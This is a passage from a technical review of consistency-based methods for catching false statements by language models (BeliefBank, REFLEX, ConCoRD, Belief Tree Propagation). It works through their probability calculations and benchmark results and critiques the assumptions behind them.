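Accuracy rose a lot here, but its gains did not match the gains in consistency. Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points without changing consistency. After one batch, the solver had raised consistency to 98.2%, but F1 was only 72.3%, against 69.2% for the raw answers. Consistency then fell slightly while F1 rose by more than 13 points. A small store of answers is easy to make consistent but contains little evidence about which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

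Two features of the test favoured the solver. First, the raw model accepted too many statements. It accepted about 98% of the true ones, but only about 54% of what it accepted was true, and the false ones included "a poodle is a bathroom". Rules about what cannot be true together are well suited to correcting this kind of error. Second, annotators labelled some statements by hand, and the researchers derived the other labels using the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforces. Making the answers obey these rules therefore moves them towards the reference labels more reliably than it would if the labels came from an independent source.

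Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test with ConCoRD, a system that finds the rules with an NLI model instead of taking them from people. Macaw-Large's raw answers scored 83.5% for consistency and 83.1% for F1. Repairing them with the hand-made rules gave higher consistency than the NLI rules did (93.4% against 92.0%) but a lower F1 (86.2% against 91.4%). With the larger Macaw-3B, the NLI rules did better on both measures.

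REFLEX was tested on a harder task, answering science questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks with 339, 500 and 784 test questions. It used Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model that can also write and score premises. The baseline was the same model choosing the option with the highest direct confidence.

| Benchmark | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
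|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy hardly changed. The system answered about two more questions correctly on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. On the EntailmentBank questions that Kassner and colleagues used to tune the system, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8%. Most of that gain disappeared on the test questions from the same benchmark, so it probably came from the tuning.

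Part of the reason is that consistency covers every rule in a graph of hundreds of statements, while accuracy depends only on the chosen option, which many repairs never affect. On the tuning questions, removing the rules that link statements to their negations reduced consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the rules that the model had written reduced it only to 93.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, which is often possible without changing the answer to the question. The comparison system also already resolved one conflict by always picking a single option, even when it had accepted several.

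BeliefBank shows that a solver can remove many false beliefs when people supply good rules. REFLEX is more discouraging for detecting false statements. It takes its rules from the same model whose errors it is meant to find, and on new questions it was no better than direct confidence at picking the right option.

### Consistent sets of false beliefs

A solver uses only labels, weights and rules, without checking statements against the world. If the model is confident enough in its false beliefs, the solver changes true ones to fit them. One REFLEX question asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model had correctly rejected river deltas, but it was confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. These two false premises entail the wrong answer. The conflict revealed an error in the premises, but the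 solver resolved it by accepting river deltas.

In a manual check of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and about another 30% involved a missing rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive losing a lung because the model had never generated the fact that people can live with one lung.

A model's answers can be perfectly consistent and still contain many errors. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, asked models how the parts of 100 everyday things fit together, such as whether the yolk of an egg surrounds the shell. They then ran a solver with rules it could not break. Violations fell from 43% to zero for GPT-3 and from 19% to zero for Macaw-11B. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.3% for GPT-3 and from 59.5% to 79.3% for Macaw-11B. These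 gains are large, although here too the researchers had derived most of the reference labels using the rules. Even with no violations, 30% of the relations in GPT-3's answers and 21% of those in Macaw's were wrong.

A repaired set of answers comes closer to the truth when the original answers were better. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models compare the positions of US states in pairs, then reversed the comparisons that did not fit a single order from west to east or from south to north. This produced fully consistent maps for both GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's answers had few conflicts, and its map looked much like the real one. Qwen2-7B's answers had many, and its map was close to a random arrangement. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues randomly reversed some of the correct comparisons. When they reversed only a few,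 their other repair method, which fits positions to the comparisons, recovered nearly the whole true order.

Those errors were deliberately scattered. If a model reversed every east–west comparison, its answers would describe a mirror image of the country, with no conflicts to repair. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy in current models either. In Potash's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was off by 0.41 in log-odds on average, roughly the distance between 50% and 60%, even when it almost matched the answer rebuilt from its parts.

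### What the weights assume about confidence

Hou and colleagues criticise systems of this kind for treating a model's scores as calibrated. BeliefBank and REFLEX both adjust the scores somewhat. BeliefBank multiplies every score by one constant, which Kassner and colleagues set using separate facts about seven other animals and plants. REFLEX replaces a score *c* with e^(9(c − 1)), because the raw scores cluster near 0 and 1. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.9 becomes 0.41, and 0.6 becomes 0.03.

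This steeper scale matters when a solver adds up the penalties for overruling beliefs. With raw scores, the penalty is 1.2 for overruling two beliefs at 0.6 and 0.99 for overruling one belief at 0.99, so the solver overrules the strong belief. If the scores were calibrated and the errors independent, that would be the wrong choice, because the two weak beliefs would both be wrong 16% of the time and the strong one only 1% of the time. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the solver's choice. On the REFLEX scale, the penalty is 0.05 for the two weak beliefs together and 0.91 for the strong one, so the solver keeps the strong one.

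Neither adjustment would help in the whale example, because both preserve the order of the scores. Overruling a false belief scored at 0.85 still incurs a larger penalty than overruling a true one scored at 0.80. The researchers also chose the constants for REFLEX to balance the different kinds of scores and rules, not to match each score to how often such statements are true. Both systems therefore always treat a higher score as a better reason to keep a label.

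The BeliefBank results count against this assumption. Only about 54% of Macaw's "yes" answers were correct. Nearly all of its "no" answers were correct, since it rejected only about 2% of the true statements. A "yes" and a "no" with the same confidence should therefore not have the same weight, but the solver applies the same penalty for overruling either. Avoiding this requires an estimate of how often statements with a given score are true, which Belief Tree Propagation obtains from labeled examples.

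## How Belief Tree Propagation computes the probability that a statement is true

Belief Tree Propagation (BTProp), developed by Hou and colleagues, treats a language model's confidence score as a measurement that can be wrong, like a medical test result. If a test is positive for 65% of sick patients and 32% of healthy ones, a positive result is only weak evidence of illness. BTProp uses statements that people have labelled true or false to estimate how often the model gives a particular score to true statements and how often it gives that score to false ones.

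It then builds a belief tree, with the root statement at the top and generated claims below it, and scores the claims. It combines all the scores into a probability that the root statement is true, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. Readers can use this probability to rank statements from most to least suspect, which they can't do with Maieutic Prompting because it gives only a verdict.

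### Building the tree

The Mount Everest sentence from Hou and colleagues puts the freezing point of water on the summit as low as −40°C. It is false, because water freezes there at about 0°C. BTProp has three ways of adding claims below a statement:

- **Decomposition.** The language model splits the statement into sub-claims, here one about the air pressure and one about the freezing point.
- **Premises.** The model writes reasons for or against a claim. One reason against the −40°C claim is that lower pressure reduces the boiling point of water, not its freezing point.
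- **Correction.** The model writes a question about the key detail in the claim, in this case the freezing point. It answers the question five times, with some randomness, and rewrites the claim to fit each answer. One rewritten version gives −2°C instead of −40°C.

A correction can be useful even if it is false. The corrected figure of −2°C is also wrong, but it contradicts the original −40°C, and the model's failure to reproduce its original figure is a reason to doubt it. When a sampled answer agrees with the claim, the "corrected" version is the claim itself and counts in its favour. Correction therefore adds a form of sampling consistency to a method that otherwise relies on logical consistency.

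BTProp always tries decomposition first and keeps the result if it contains more than one sub-claim. Otherwise, the model chooses between premises and correction using rules and examples in its prompt. In the experiments, the tree had at most two levels below the root. Only the root could be split, on the assumption that the claims below it were already simple. Corrections had no children because they are so similar to the claims they correct. When the root was split, the first level therefore consisted of sub-claims, and the second level of premises or corrections for each sub-claim.

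The appendix shows that in BTProp, the model first judges whether the claim is true. If it judges the claim true, it writes only supporting premises. It writes contradicting premises only if it judges the claim false. Maieutic Prompting, by contrast, elicits reasons on both sides. When a model is confident in a false claim, its BTProp premises will therefore usually support that claim, and they can count against it only if the model then gives them low scores. The model's initial judgement doesn't always match its direct score for the claim. In one published tree, the model wrote contradicting premises for a claim that it had scored 0.99.

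Most nodes receive a direct confidence score, but corrections automatically receive a score of 1 because the model has just offered them as answers. This saves one model call per correction, and Hou and colleagues report that it did not reduce performance.

### From entailment labels to logical relations

For each premise or correction and the claim directly above it (its parent), BTProp converts the NLI model's two labels, one for each direction, into a single relation:

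| Parent to child | Child to parent | Relation | What the relation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entails | Entails | Equivalence | Both are true or both are false |
| Entails | Neutral | Entailment | The child is a necessary consequence of the parent |
| Neutral | Entails | Reverse entailment | The child is a sufficient reason for the parent |
| Contradicts in at least one direction | Any label | Contradiction | They cannot both be true |
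| Neutral | Neutral | None | BTProp discards the child |

The fourth row also covers cases where only the comparison from child to parent gives a contradiction. In logic, contradiction holds in both directions, but a classifier can return different labels for the two orders.

The relation depends only on these labels, so a premise the model wrote to support a claim can end up counting against it. When a premise makes a claim more likely without guaranteeing it, BTProp loses that evidence if the classifier labels the pair neutral in both directions, and overstates it if the classifier labels the pair an entailment.

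BTProp skips this step for sub-claims and assumes that together they are equivalent to the statement they came from. If the language model leaves out or changes part of that statement during decomposition, the NLI model will not detect the error.

### Hidden truth and observed scores

BTProp combines the confidence score for each claim with the logical relation for each link using a hidden Markov tree. In this probability model, each node has a hidden variable, Z, for whether the claim is true, and an observed variable, S, for its confidence score. The score depends only on whether that claim is true, and the claim's truth is linked to the rest of the tree only through its parent and children.

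*Wavelet-based statistical signal processing using hidden Markov models* (Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk, 1998) introduced such trees to analyse signals, along with an "upward-downward" algorithm for calculating the probabilities of the hidden variables. *Computational methods for hidden Markov tree models* (Durand, Goncalves and Guédon, 2004) proposed a new version because the original had numerical limitations. BTProp needs only the upward half because it computes only the root's probability.

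The calculation requires two tables and a prior probability of 0.5 for the root. The first table contains the emission probabilities, which are how often true and false statements receive each score. Hou and colleagues estimated them with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on the first 120 passages of the SelfCheckGPT biography data. They sorted the scores into five ranges and counted the true and false sentences in each. The last two rows below follow from their figures.

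| | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true statements with this score | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Share of false statements with this score | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| True share divided by false share | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 2.03 |
| Probability of truth from this score alone | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

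The published paper explains one entry in the table incorrectly. It gives 0.65 as the probability that a false statement scores 0.95, but in the table that probability is 0.32, and 0.65 is the probability for a true statement. The first version by Hou and colleagues, from June 2024, has the same table without the incorrect sentence.

In the table, only scores of at least 0.9 count as evidence for a statement. A score of 0.8 counts against it, because a larger share of false statements than of true ones scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A score of 0.8 even gives a slightly lower probability of truth than 0.5 does, but this may be due to chance, because only about 20 true sentences scored in that range. The first half of the dataset contains about 260 true sentences if it is typical of the whole, which *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) reports has 1,908 sentences from 238 passages, with 27% of the sentences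 accurate.

This is a bigger change than the adjustments in BeliefBank and REFLEX, where a higher score always meant stronger support. It also means that BTProp gives a root scored 0.91 and one scored 0.99 the same starting probability, so it can't use any information in the difference between them.

### What a claim's truth implies about its children

The second table contains the transition probabilities. For a premise or a correction, they give the probability that the child is true, given whether the parent is true:

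| | Equivalence | Entailment | Reverse entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent is true | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Parent is false | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The zeros and ones follow from logic. If the parent entails the child and the parent is true, the child must be true. Logic does not determine the other values. For example, two contradictory claims can both be false, so learning that one is false does not show whether the other is true. Hou and colleagues treat these undetermined values as adjustable settings and set them all to 0.5.

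BTProp uses a joint rule for sub-claims because a statement is true exactly when all of its sub-claims are true. With *m* sub-claims, there are 2^*m* possible patterns of true and false, and all but one contain a false sub-claim. If the statement is false, BTProp gives each of these 2^*m* − 1 patterns the same probability. For example, if a statement with two sub-claims is false, there is a one-third probability that only the first is false, one third that only the second is, and one third that both are.

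### The upward recursion

Let β(z, u) be the probability of all the scores at claim *u* and below it, given that *u* has truth value *z* (true or false). A claim with no children has only its own score, so its β comes straight from the emission table. For any other claim,

β(z, u) = P(S_u | Z_u = z) × Σ P(truth values of the children | Z_u = z) × Π β(Z_v, v)

The first factor is the emission probability of the claim's own score. The sum runs over every combination of truth values for the children, and each term multiplies the probability of that combination by the β values of all the children *v*.

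The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that a claim's own score is independent of everything below it in the tree, given the claim's truth value, which lets us multiply by the first factor. The second is that the scores in the children's separate branches are independent of each other, given the children's truth values, which lets us multiply the β values. We don't know the children's truth values, so we sum over all possible combinations of them.

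For premises and corrections, BTProp also assumes that the children's truth values are independent of each other once we know whether the parent is true. The sum then separates into one factor for each child:

factor for child v = P(v true | Z_u = z) × β(true, v) + P(v false | Z_u = z) × β(false, v)

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. At the root, Bayes' rule gives

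P(root true | all scores) = β(true, root) / (β(true, root) + β(false, root))

The prior doesn't appear because a prior of 0.5 multiplies every term equally and cancels out.

### A root statement scored 0.95

If a model gives the root statement a direct confidence of 0.95 and there are no other claims, the probability that the statement is true is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32) = 0.67.

Now add a premise that contradicts the root and also scores 0.95. If the root is true, the premise must be false, and a false claim scores this high with probability 0.32. If the root is false, the premise has an equal chance of being true or false, so the probability of its score is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485. This gives

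- β(true, root) = 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.208
- β(false, root) = 0.32 × 0.485 = 0.155

and the probability that the root is true is 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.155) = 0.57. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Claims added below a root scored 0.95 | Probability of their scores if the root is true | Probability of their scores if the root is false | Probability that the root is true |
|---|---|---|---|
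| None | – | – | 0.67 |
| One contradicting premise scored 0.95 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.57 |
| Two contradicting premises scored 0.95 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.47 |
| Two supporting premises scored 0.95 | 0.235 | 0.102 | 0.82 |
| Two sub-claims scored 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.59 |
| One contradicting correction | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.45 |

The supporting premises here are sufficient reasons, meaning each entails the root. If the root entailed them instead, the result would be 0.78 rather than 0.82.

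If the root is true, both sub-claims must be true, so the probability of their scores is 0.65 × 0.12 = 0.078. If the root is false, the probability is 0.65 × 0.30 when only the second sub-claim is false, 0.32 × 0.12 when only the first is, and 0.32 × 0.30 when both are. The average of these three values is 0.110.

For the correction, Hou and colleagues use special emission values of 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. They tuned these values on the same biography passages because doing so improved performance. The correction contributes 0.2 if the root is true, since the correction is then false, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 if the root is false. With the ordinary emission table, one correction would have lowered the root's probability only to 0.57, as a premise does.

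The 4 to 1 ratio between these values represents the reliability that BTProp assigns to the model's sampled answers. The values can't be ordinary emission probabilities, because every correction scores 1 by design, so the score doesn't distinguish true corrections from false ones.

The effect of an alternative therefore depends more on whether it enters the tree as a premise or as a correction than on the model's score for it. In the Australian example above, the model gave 0.9 to Sydney and 0.8 to Canberra. If the Canberra claim enters as a premise, its score of 0.8 counts as evidence that it is false, and the probability for Sydney rises from 0.67 to 0.72. If the same claim enters as a correction, the probability for Sydney falls to 0.45.

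Evidence from the second level of the tree affects the root only through the first level. Suppose the root and both of its sub-claims score 0.95, which gives the root a probability of 0.83. If one sub-claim receives a contradicting correction, its β values become 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 for true and 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 for false. Applying the decomposition rule to these values lowers the root's probability to 0.72. Three contradicting corrections below that sub-claim would lower it to 0.34.

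### Why a single premise changes so little

The size of each effect is easier to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A root scored 0.95 has odds of 0.65 / 0.32 = 2.03. One contradicting premise with the same score divides them by 0.485 / 0.32 = 1.52, which leaves 1.34. A second such premise divides them by 1.52 again, which leaves 0.88, so the root becomes more likely false than true only after the second premise.

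One contradicting premise lowers the root's probability by only 10 percentage points, partly because a high score is weak evidence that the premise is true. Almost a third of false statements score at least 0.9. With a perfectly reliable score, one true contradicting premise would reduce the root's probability to zero. If a model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 80% of true statements and 10% of false ones, the root would start at 0.89, and one contradicting premise would lower it to 0.64, a drop of 25 percentage points.

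The link between the claims also weakens the evidence. A contradicting premise can be false even when the root is false, so a high score for the premise supports "the root is false" less strongly than it supports the premise. The strongest contradicting claim is the exact negation of the root, because one of the two must be true. If both scored 0.95, the evidence would cancel and the root should have a probability of 0.50, but BTProp would give 0.57 because its contradiction relation always allows both claims to be false. REFLEX avoids this with a separate rule for negations.

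The open cases in the transition table also make necessary and sufficient claims affect the root too similarly. A necessary consequence scored 0.10 lowers our root from 0.67 to 0.54. A sufficient reason with the same score should hardly matter, but it lowers the root to 0.59, which is almost as large a drop, because BTProp assumes that any sufficient reason is true half the time when the root is true. That rate would be far too high for a very specific reason, such as one particular date, and too low for a reason that applies in almost every case.

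The small changes make sense because the scores are unreliable. The solvers in Maieutic Prompting and REFLEX can reverse a verdict because of a slight difference in weights. In BTProp, a slight difference usually leaves the probability near 0.5, which shows the user that the evidence is nearly balanced. But BTProp needs many claims to make a large correction, and it can add up their evidence correctly only if the claims are sufficiently independent.

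### Independence between errors and between claims

BTProp assumes that errors in the scores are independent of each other once we know which claims are true. Hou and colleagues expect BTProp to correct most errors if they are "sporadic". But when a single misconception raises several scores, the calculation counts it several times and produces an overconfident estimate.

Belief Tree Propagation counts repeated premises as separate evidence, as Maieutic Prompting does. In our example, one supporting premise scored 0.95 raises the root's probability from 0.67 to 0.75, and five premises with that score raise it to 0.94, even if all five paraphrase one reason.

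The hidden variable in *Illusions of Confidence* (2026) describes the model's knowledge rather than the truth of each claim. The method takes a fact and several neighbouring facts whose correct answers are known, and estimates the odds that the model's belief is "structured" rather than "unstructured", given that the model answers all the questions correctly. This shared variable allows answers about one subject to be related. BTProp has no variable for how much a model knows about a subject. But the calculation in *Illusions of Confidence* requires the correct answers in advance, so it cannot replace BTProp when the truth of the root is unknown.

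The claims can also depend on each other in ways that the tree leaves out, most clearly when they are corrections of the same statement. If a model answers −2°C, −5°C and −10°C, at most one of these can be the freezing point. In one of the published trees, the model gives a historian three different years of death. But BTProp compares each correction only with its parent. If the root is false, it gives each correction an independent 50% chance of being true, which allows all three to be true together.

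This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Three contradicting corrections lower our root's probability from 0.67 to 0.12. If we instead assume that at most one correction is true, and give equal probability to each being the true one and to all three being false, the result is 0.38. The root is still probably false, but with far less certainty.

Corrections that match the root also have a strong effect. If BTProp keeps all five samples as separate children, two matching and three contradicting samples leave our root at about 0.67, while three matching and two contradicting samples raise it to 0.95. This is reasonable if answers the model repeats tend to be right, but a model can also repeat a wrong answer.

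A less obvious problem with the rule for sub-claims is that a statement with a doubtful detail can become more credible because it also contains several details that the model accepts. Suppose one sub-claim scores 0.10 and all the others score 0.95. The probability of our root falls from 0.67 to 0.59 with two sub-claims in total, but it is 0.68 with three and 0.74 with four.

This is consistent with the rule that a statement is no more probable than its least probable part, because the calculation also raises the probability of the doubtful sub-claim, in effect treating its low score as a mistake. The calculation assumes that a false statement with four parts has about two false ones on average, so it treats three accepted parts as strong evidence that the whole statement, including the doubtful part, is true. If a false statement with four parts always had exactly one false part, the result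 would be 0.67, the same as without decomposition. Even then, the low score would not make the statement less probable, because the scores are too unreliable for one to outweigh the other three.

### Wrong links

BTProp treats the relation from the NLI model as certain. *FactReasoner* (2025), which checks long answers against external documents, uses a similar network of claims but gives each link a probability. It takes this probability from the one a language model assigns to the word "entailment" or "contradiction".

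Treating a mildly uncertain link as certain makes little difference. Suppose a premise with a score of 0.95 has an 80% chance of contradicting our root and a 20% chance of being irrelevant. Accounting for that uncertainty would lower the root's probability to 0.60, while BTProp, which treats the contradiction as certain, lowers it to 0.57. A reversed link causes a larger error. If a premise entails the root but the NLI model labels it a contradiction, the root's probability ends up at 0.57 when it should be 0.75.

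### The uniform prior

BTProp uses a prior probability of 0.5 that a root statement is true, but in the biography data 27% of root statements are true. With a prior of 0.27, a root statement with a score of 0.95 would have a 0.43 probability of being true instead of 0.67. This prior could have been estimated from the same labelled passages used for the emission table.

Readers should therefore be careful about treating the output as a probability. The prior doesn't affect how statements are ranked, however, because changing it multiplies the odds of every root by the same number. Hou and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1 score, so a different prior would move the threshold but leave the score unchanged. They did not report whether the final probabilities were calibrated.

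The values of 0.5 in the transition table matter more, because they act as priors for the generated claims and affect the ranking. With a uniform prior for the root, a sufficient reason has a probability of only 0.25 before BTProp uses any scores, because it is true half the time when the root is true and never when the root is false. A necessary consequence starts at 0.75. Both figures follow from setting the table values to 0.5 for convenience, not from measuring how often generated premises are true. If a sufficient reason were true 90% of the time when the root is true, one such premise with a score of 0.95 would raise our root to 0.80 instead of 0.75.

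### One emission table for different subjects and models

Hou and colleagues applied the emission table from some of the biographies to the rest of the biography data and to two other datasets, FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. The same score may mean something different when the subject changes. For example, a model might be overconfident about an obscure person's date of birth but fairly reliable about basic chemistry, and the table would then cause BTProp to give too little weight to its chemistry scores. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), the source of the FactCheckGPT data, includes claims about genes, black holes and personal awards, so the reliability of a model's scores can vary even within a single dataset.

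The table comes from full sentences in generated biographies, but BTProp also applies it to sub-claims and premises. These are usually shorter, and a premise is often a general principle rather than a detail about one person. The language model also writes the premises itself, and may tend to give high scores to claims it has just generated as reasons. If false premises receive high scores more often than false biography sentences do, BTProp gives each premise too much weight.

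Finally, Hou and colleagues estimated the table from GPT-3.5 and reused it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller open-weight model. Llama sometimes refused to judge a statement without more context, so they gave it a longer prompt than GPT-3.5's, which told it to answer "false" whenever checking a statement required outside information. This instruction probably lowers the scores of many true but obscure statements, so a low score from Llama should count less against a claim than the same score from GPT-3.5.

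An error in the table can change the ranking as well as the probabilities. If a high score from one model is much stronger evidence than the table assumes, BTProp gives too little weight to every accepted claim and, in comparison, too much to the special values for corrections. Using BTProp properly with a new model would therefore require labelled statements, preferably on the same subject, that the new model has scored. A few hundred are enough for a rough table for the root alone. Estimating separate rates for premises would also require people to label the claims the model generates.

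## How Belief Tree Propagation performed against direct confidence

Hou and colleagues compared BTProp with direct confidence on three collections of machine-written text that people had already checked for errors. They had used half of Wikibio-GPT3, the biography data, to produce the emission table, so they tested only on the other half. FELM-Science contains answers on scientific subjects, split into short segments. FactCheckGPT covers a mix of topics, and each of its statements makes a single claim, so BTProp had nothing to decompose and used only premises and corrections.

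Many sentences in the first two collections, such as "He was born in London", cannot be understood on their own, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to replace the pronouns with full names. They also removed segments such as "Sure!", which were labeled "true" even though they state no fact.

The judges were GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The chain-of-thought baseline combined 20 answers, and the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT also used 20 samples. Each table cell gives AUROC and then AUC-PR for detecting false statements, both in percent.

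| Dataset and judge | Direct confidence | Chain of thought | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibio-GPT3, GPT-3.5 | 73.1 / 85.7 | 71.3 / 83.4 | **82.6 / 91.3** | 80.7 / 90.4 |
| Wikibio-GPT3, Llama | 71.0 / 85.7 | 72.0 / 84.4 | **77.0 / 86.8** | 74.0 / 86.2 |
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | 75.5 / 37.2 | 56.3 / 19.0 | 77.4 / 45.7 | **79.1 / 52.3** |
| FELM-Science, Llama | 76.1 / 38.2 | 61.6 / 25.7 | **77.8** / 39.5 | **77.8 / 48.2** |
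| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | 76.0 / 52.6 | 66.5 / 38.9 | 74.9 / 49.7 | **79.4 / 54.3** |
| FactCheckGPT, Llama | 71.9 / 47.6 | 72.5 / 43.3 | 72.5 / 46.4 | **73.9 / 49.1** |

BTProp beat direct confidence in all twelve comparisons. With GPT-3.5, its AUROC was 7.6 points higher on the biographies, 3.6 on FELM-Science and 3.4 on FactCheckGPT. With Llama, the gains were only 3.0, 1.7 and 2.0 points, perhaps because BTProp used an emission table made for GPT-3.5 to interpret Llama's scores.

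On FELM-Science, BTProp's gain in AUC-PR was 15.1 points with GPT-3.5 and 10.0 with Llama, much larger than its gain in AUROC. False segments make up at most about 16% of the data, since otherwise flagging every segment would give a better F1 score than one of the baselines reached at its best threshold. AUC-PR gives extra weight to the statements ranked as most suspect, so BTProp's main improvement was there. Someone with time to check only a few segments would benefit more than the AUROC figures suggest.

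SelfCheckGPT outperformed BTProp on the biographies with both models. Resampling whole biographies may work well for people the model knows little about, because the invented details change each time. Semantic entropy shows a similar pattern, with a GPT-3.5 AUROC of 70.8 on the biographies but only 59.1 and 56.3 on the other two datasets.

Chain of thought did worst on FELM-Science. Hou and colleagues report that the model tended to accept whatever sentence it received, even when it reasoned first.

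### The claimed gain of 3% to 9%

The results table doesn't support the abstract's claim that BTProp improves on the best existing methods by 3% to 9% in AUROC and AUC-PR. The body of the paper limits this claim to FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT, since SelfCheckGPT won on the biographies, but the range doesn't fit those two datasets either. On FELM-Science, BTProp's lead over the best baseline in AUROC is 1.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 0 with Llama, and in AUC-PR it is 6.6 and 4.7. On FactCheckGPT, the leads are 3.4 and 1.4 points in AUROC and 1.7 and 1.5 in AUC-PR. Only three of these eight gaps are as large as 3 points, and none reaches 9. The relative improvements don't match the claim either, because they range from 0% to 14%.

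The "9%" may come from Llama's AUC-PR on FELM-Science, where BTProp was 8.7 points ahead of SelfCheckGPT. But another baseline, Focus, which scores a text using the judge model's token probabilities, scored 43.5 on the same test, 4.7 points behind BTProp.

Gaps of one to three points are also small compared with the likely sampling error, which the paper doesn't report. *Factcheck-Bench* contains 661 factual claims. If about a quarter of them are false, the standard error of a single AUROC near 76 is a little over two points. The difference between two methods is somewhat more certain than that, because both judged the same claims, but any one of the smaller gaps could still be due to chance. The evidence that BTProp beats direct confidence comes mostly from the consistent direction of the results, and the twelve comparisons are not independent, since they share three datasets.

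### Maieutic Prompting on the same data

Hou and colleagues also ran Maieutic Prompting on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT, with the prompts that Jung and colleagues had written for CREAK. It returns only a verdict, so it has no AUROC. Its F1 scores were well below those of direct confidence:

| F1 score | Direct confidence | Maieutic Prompting | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 | 56.5 |
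| FELM-Science, Llama | 44.0 | 22.9 | 51.3 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | 53.6 | 35.0 | 60.2 |
| FactCheckGPT, Llama | 50.8 | 39.8 | 55.3 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maieutic Prompting. Every other method used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, but Maieutic Prompting returns only verdicts, so it has no threshold to adjust. Its accuracy was slightly higher than that of direct confidence in three of the four cases. On FELM-Science, however, a detector that never flagged anything would be right at least 84% of the time, compared with 82.6% for Maieutic Prompting with GPT-3.5.

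Maieutic Prompting's large advantage on commonsense questions did not carry over to finding errors in generated text. The reason is unclear because both the model and the baseline differed from those in the original experiments. GPT-3.5-turbo, unlike the early GPT-3 model, may already have given useful direct answers, which Maieutic Prompting ignores.

### Judging text that the same model wrote

Other models wrote the text in the three datasets, but users often want to check a model's own output. Hou and colleagues tested this case by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct write biographies and then judge the claims in them. FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, split the biographies into claims and labeled each one true or false.

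BTProp's AUROC was 76.5, compared with 67.7 for direct confidence. This 8.8-point gap is larger than any in the main table, even though the judge was the smaller model. The result fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are too confident in their own replies, although here the claims did not appear as part of an earlier conversation.

CCP, which uses the probabilities of the tokens the model generated, needs much less computation than BTProp. Its AUROC of 75.8 came close to BTProp's, and its AUC-PR was higher, at 78.1 to 75.5. Both CCP and the usual form of BTProp need access to token probabilities. The test did not include SelfCheckGPT, which had been the best method on biographies.

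### Corrections helped most

BTProp adds three kinds of claims. To find out which are useful, Hou and colleagues ran it on FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, using only one kind at a time.

| Claims added to the tree | AUROC | AUC-PR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 79.1 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| Corrections only | 77.4 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| Premises only | 70.2 | 30.7 | 40.4 |
| Sub-claims only | 67.9 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
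| None (direct confidence) | 75.5 | 37.2 | 42.1 |

BTProp ranked statements worse than direct confidence did when it used only premises (5.3 points of AUROC lower) or only sub-claims (7.6 points lower). Only corrections improved the ranking when used alone.

Corrections are the part of BTProp closest to sampling consistency. SelfCheckGPT, which relies on sampling consistency alone, had the same AUROC on this dataset (77.4) and a slightly lower AUC-PR (45.7). So more than half of BTProp's advantage over direct confidence could come from asking the model again, without using premises.

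The full method, which adds premises and sub-claims, still beat corrections alone by 1.7 points of AUROC and 4.8 of AUC-PR. Hou and colleagues did not test the three kinds of statement in pairs, so we can't tell whether premises, sub-claims or both were responsible for the gain. Sub-claims might help mainly by making corrections more effective. The correction step generates a question about one key detail, so it could miss the false one in a sentence with three facts. Splitting the sentence first allows a separate question about each fact.

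We can also only guess why premises alone did so badly. One likely cause is that BTProp first sorts the root's score into one of five ranges, while direct confidence ranks statements by the exact score. We can roughly estimate the resulting loss from the emission table. Ranking biography sentences by range, with ties counted as half, gives an AUROC of about 68, while the exact scores reached 73.1 on the other half of the biographies. If the loss is similar on FELM-Science, sorting the scores into ranges would explain most of the drop for both premises and sub-claims. Running BTProp on the root alone would settle this, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

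A second possible cause is that the model writes only supporting premises for a false statement it believes, which can make the statement look better supported. The rule for combining sub-claims could have a similar effect, since several accepted details can outweigh one doubtful one.

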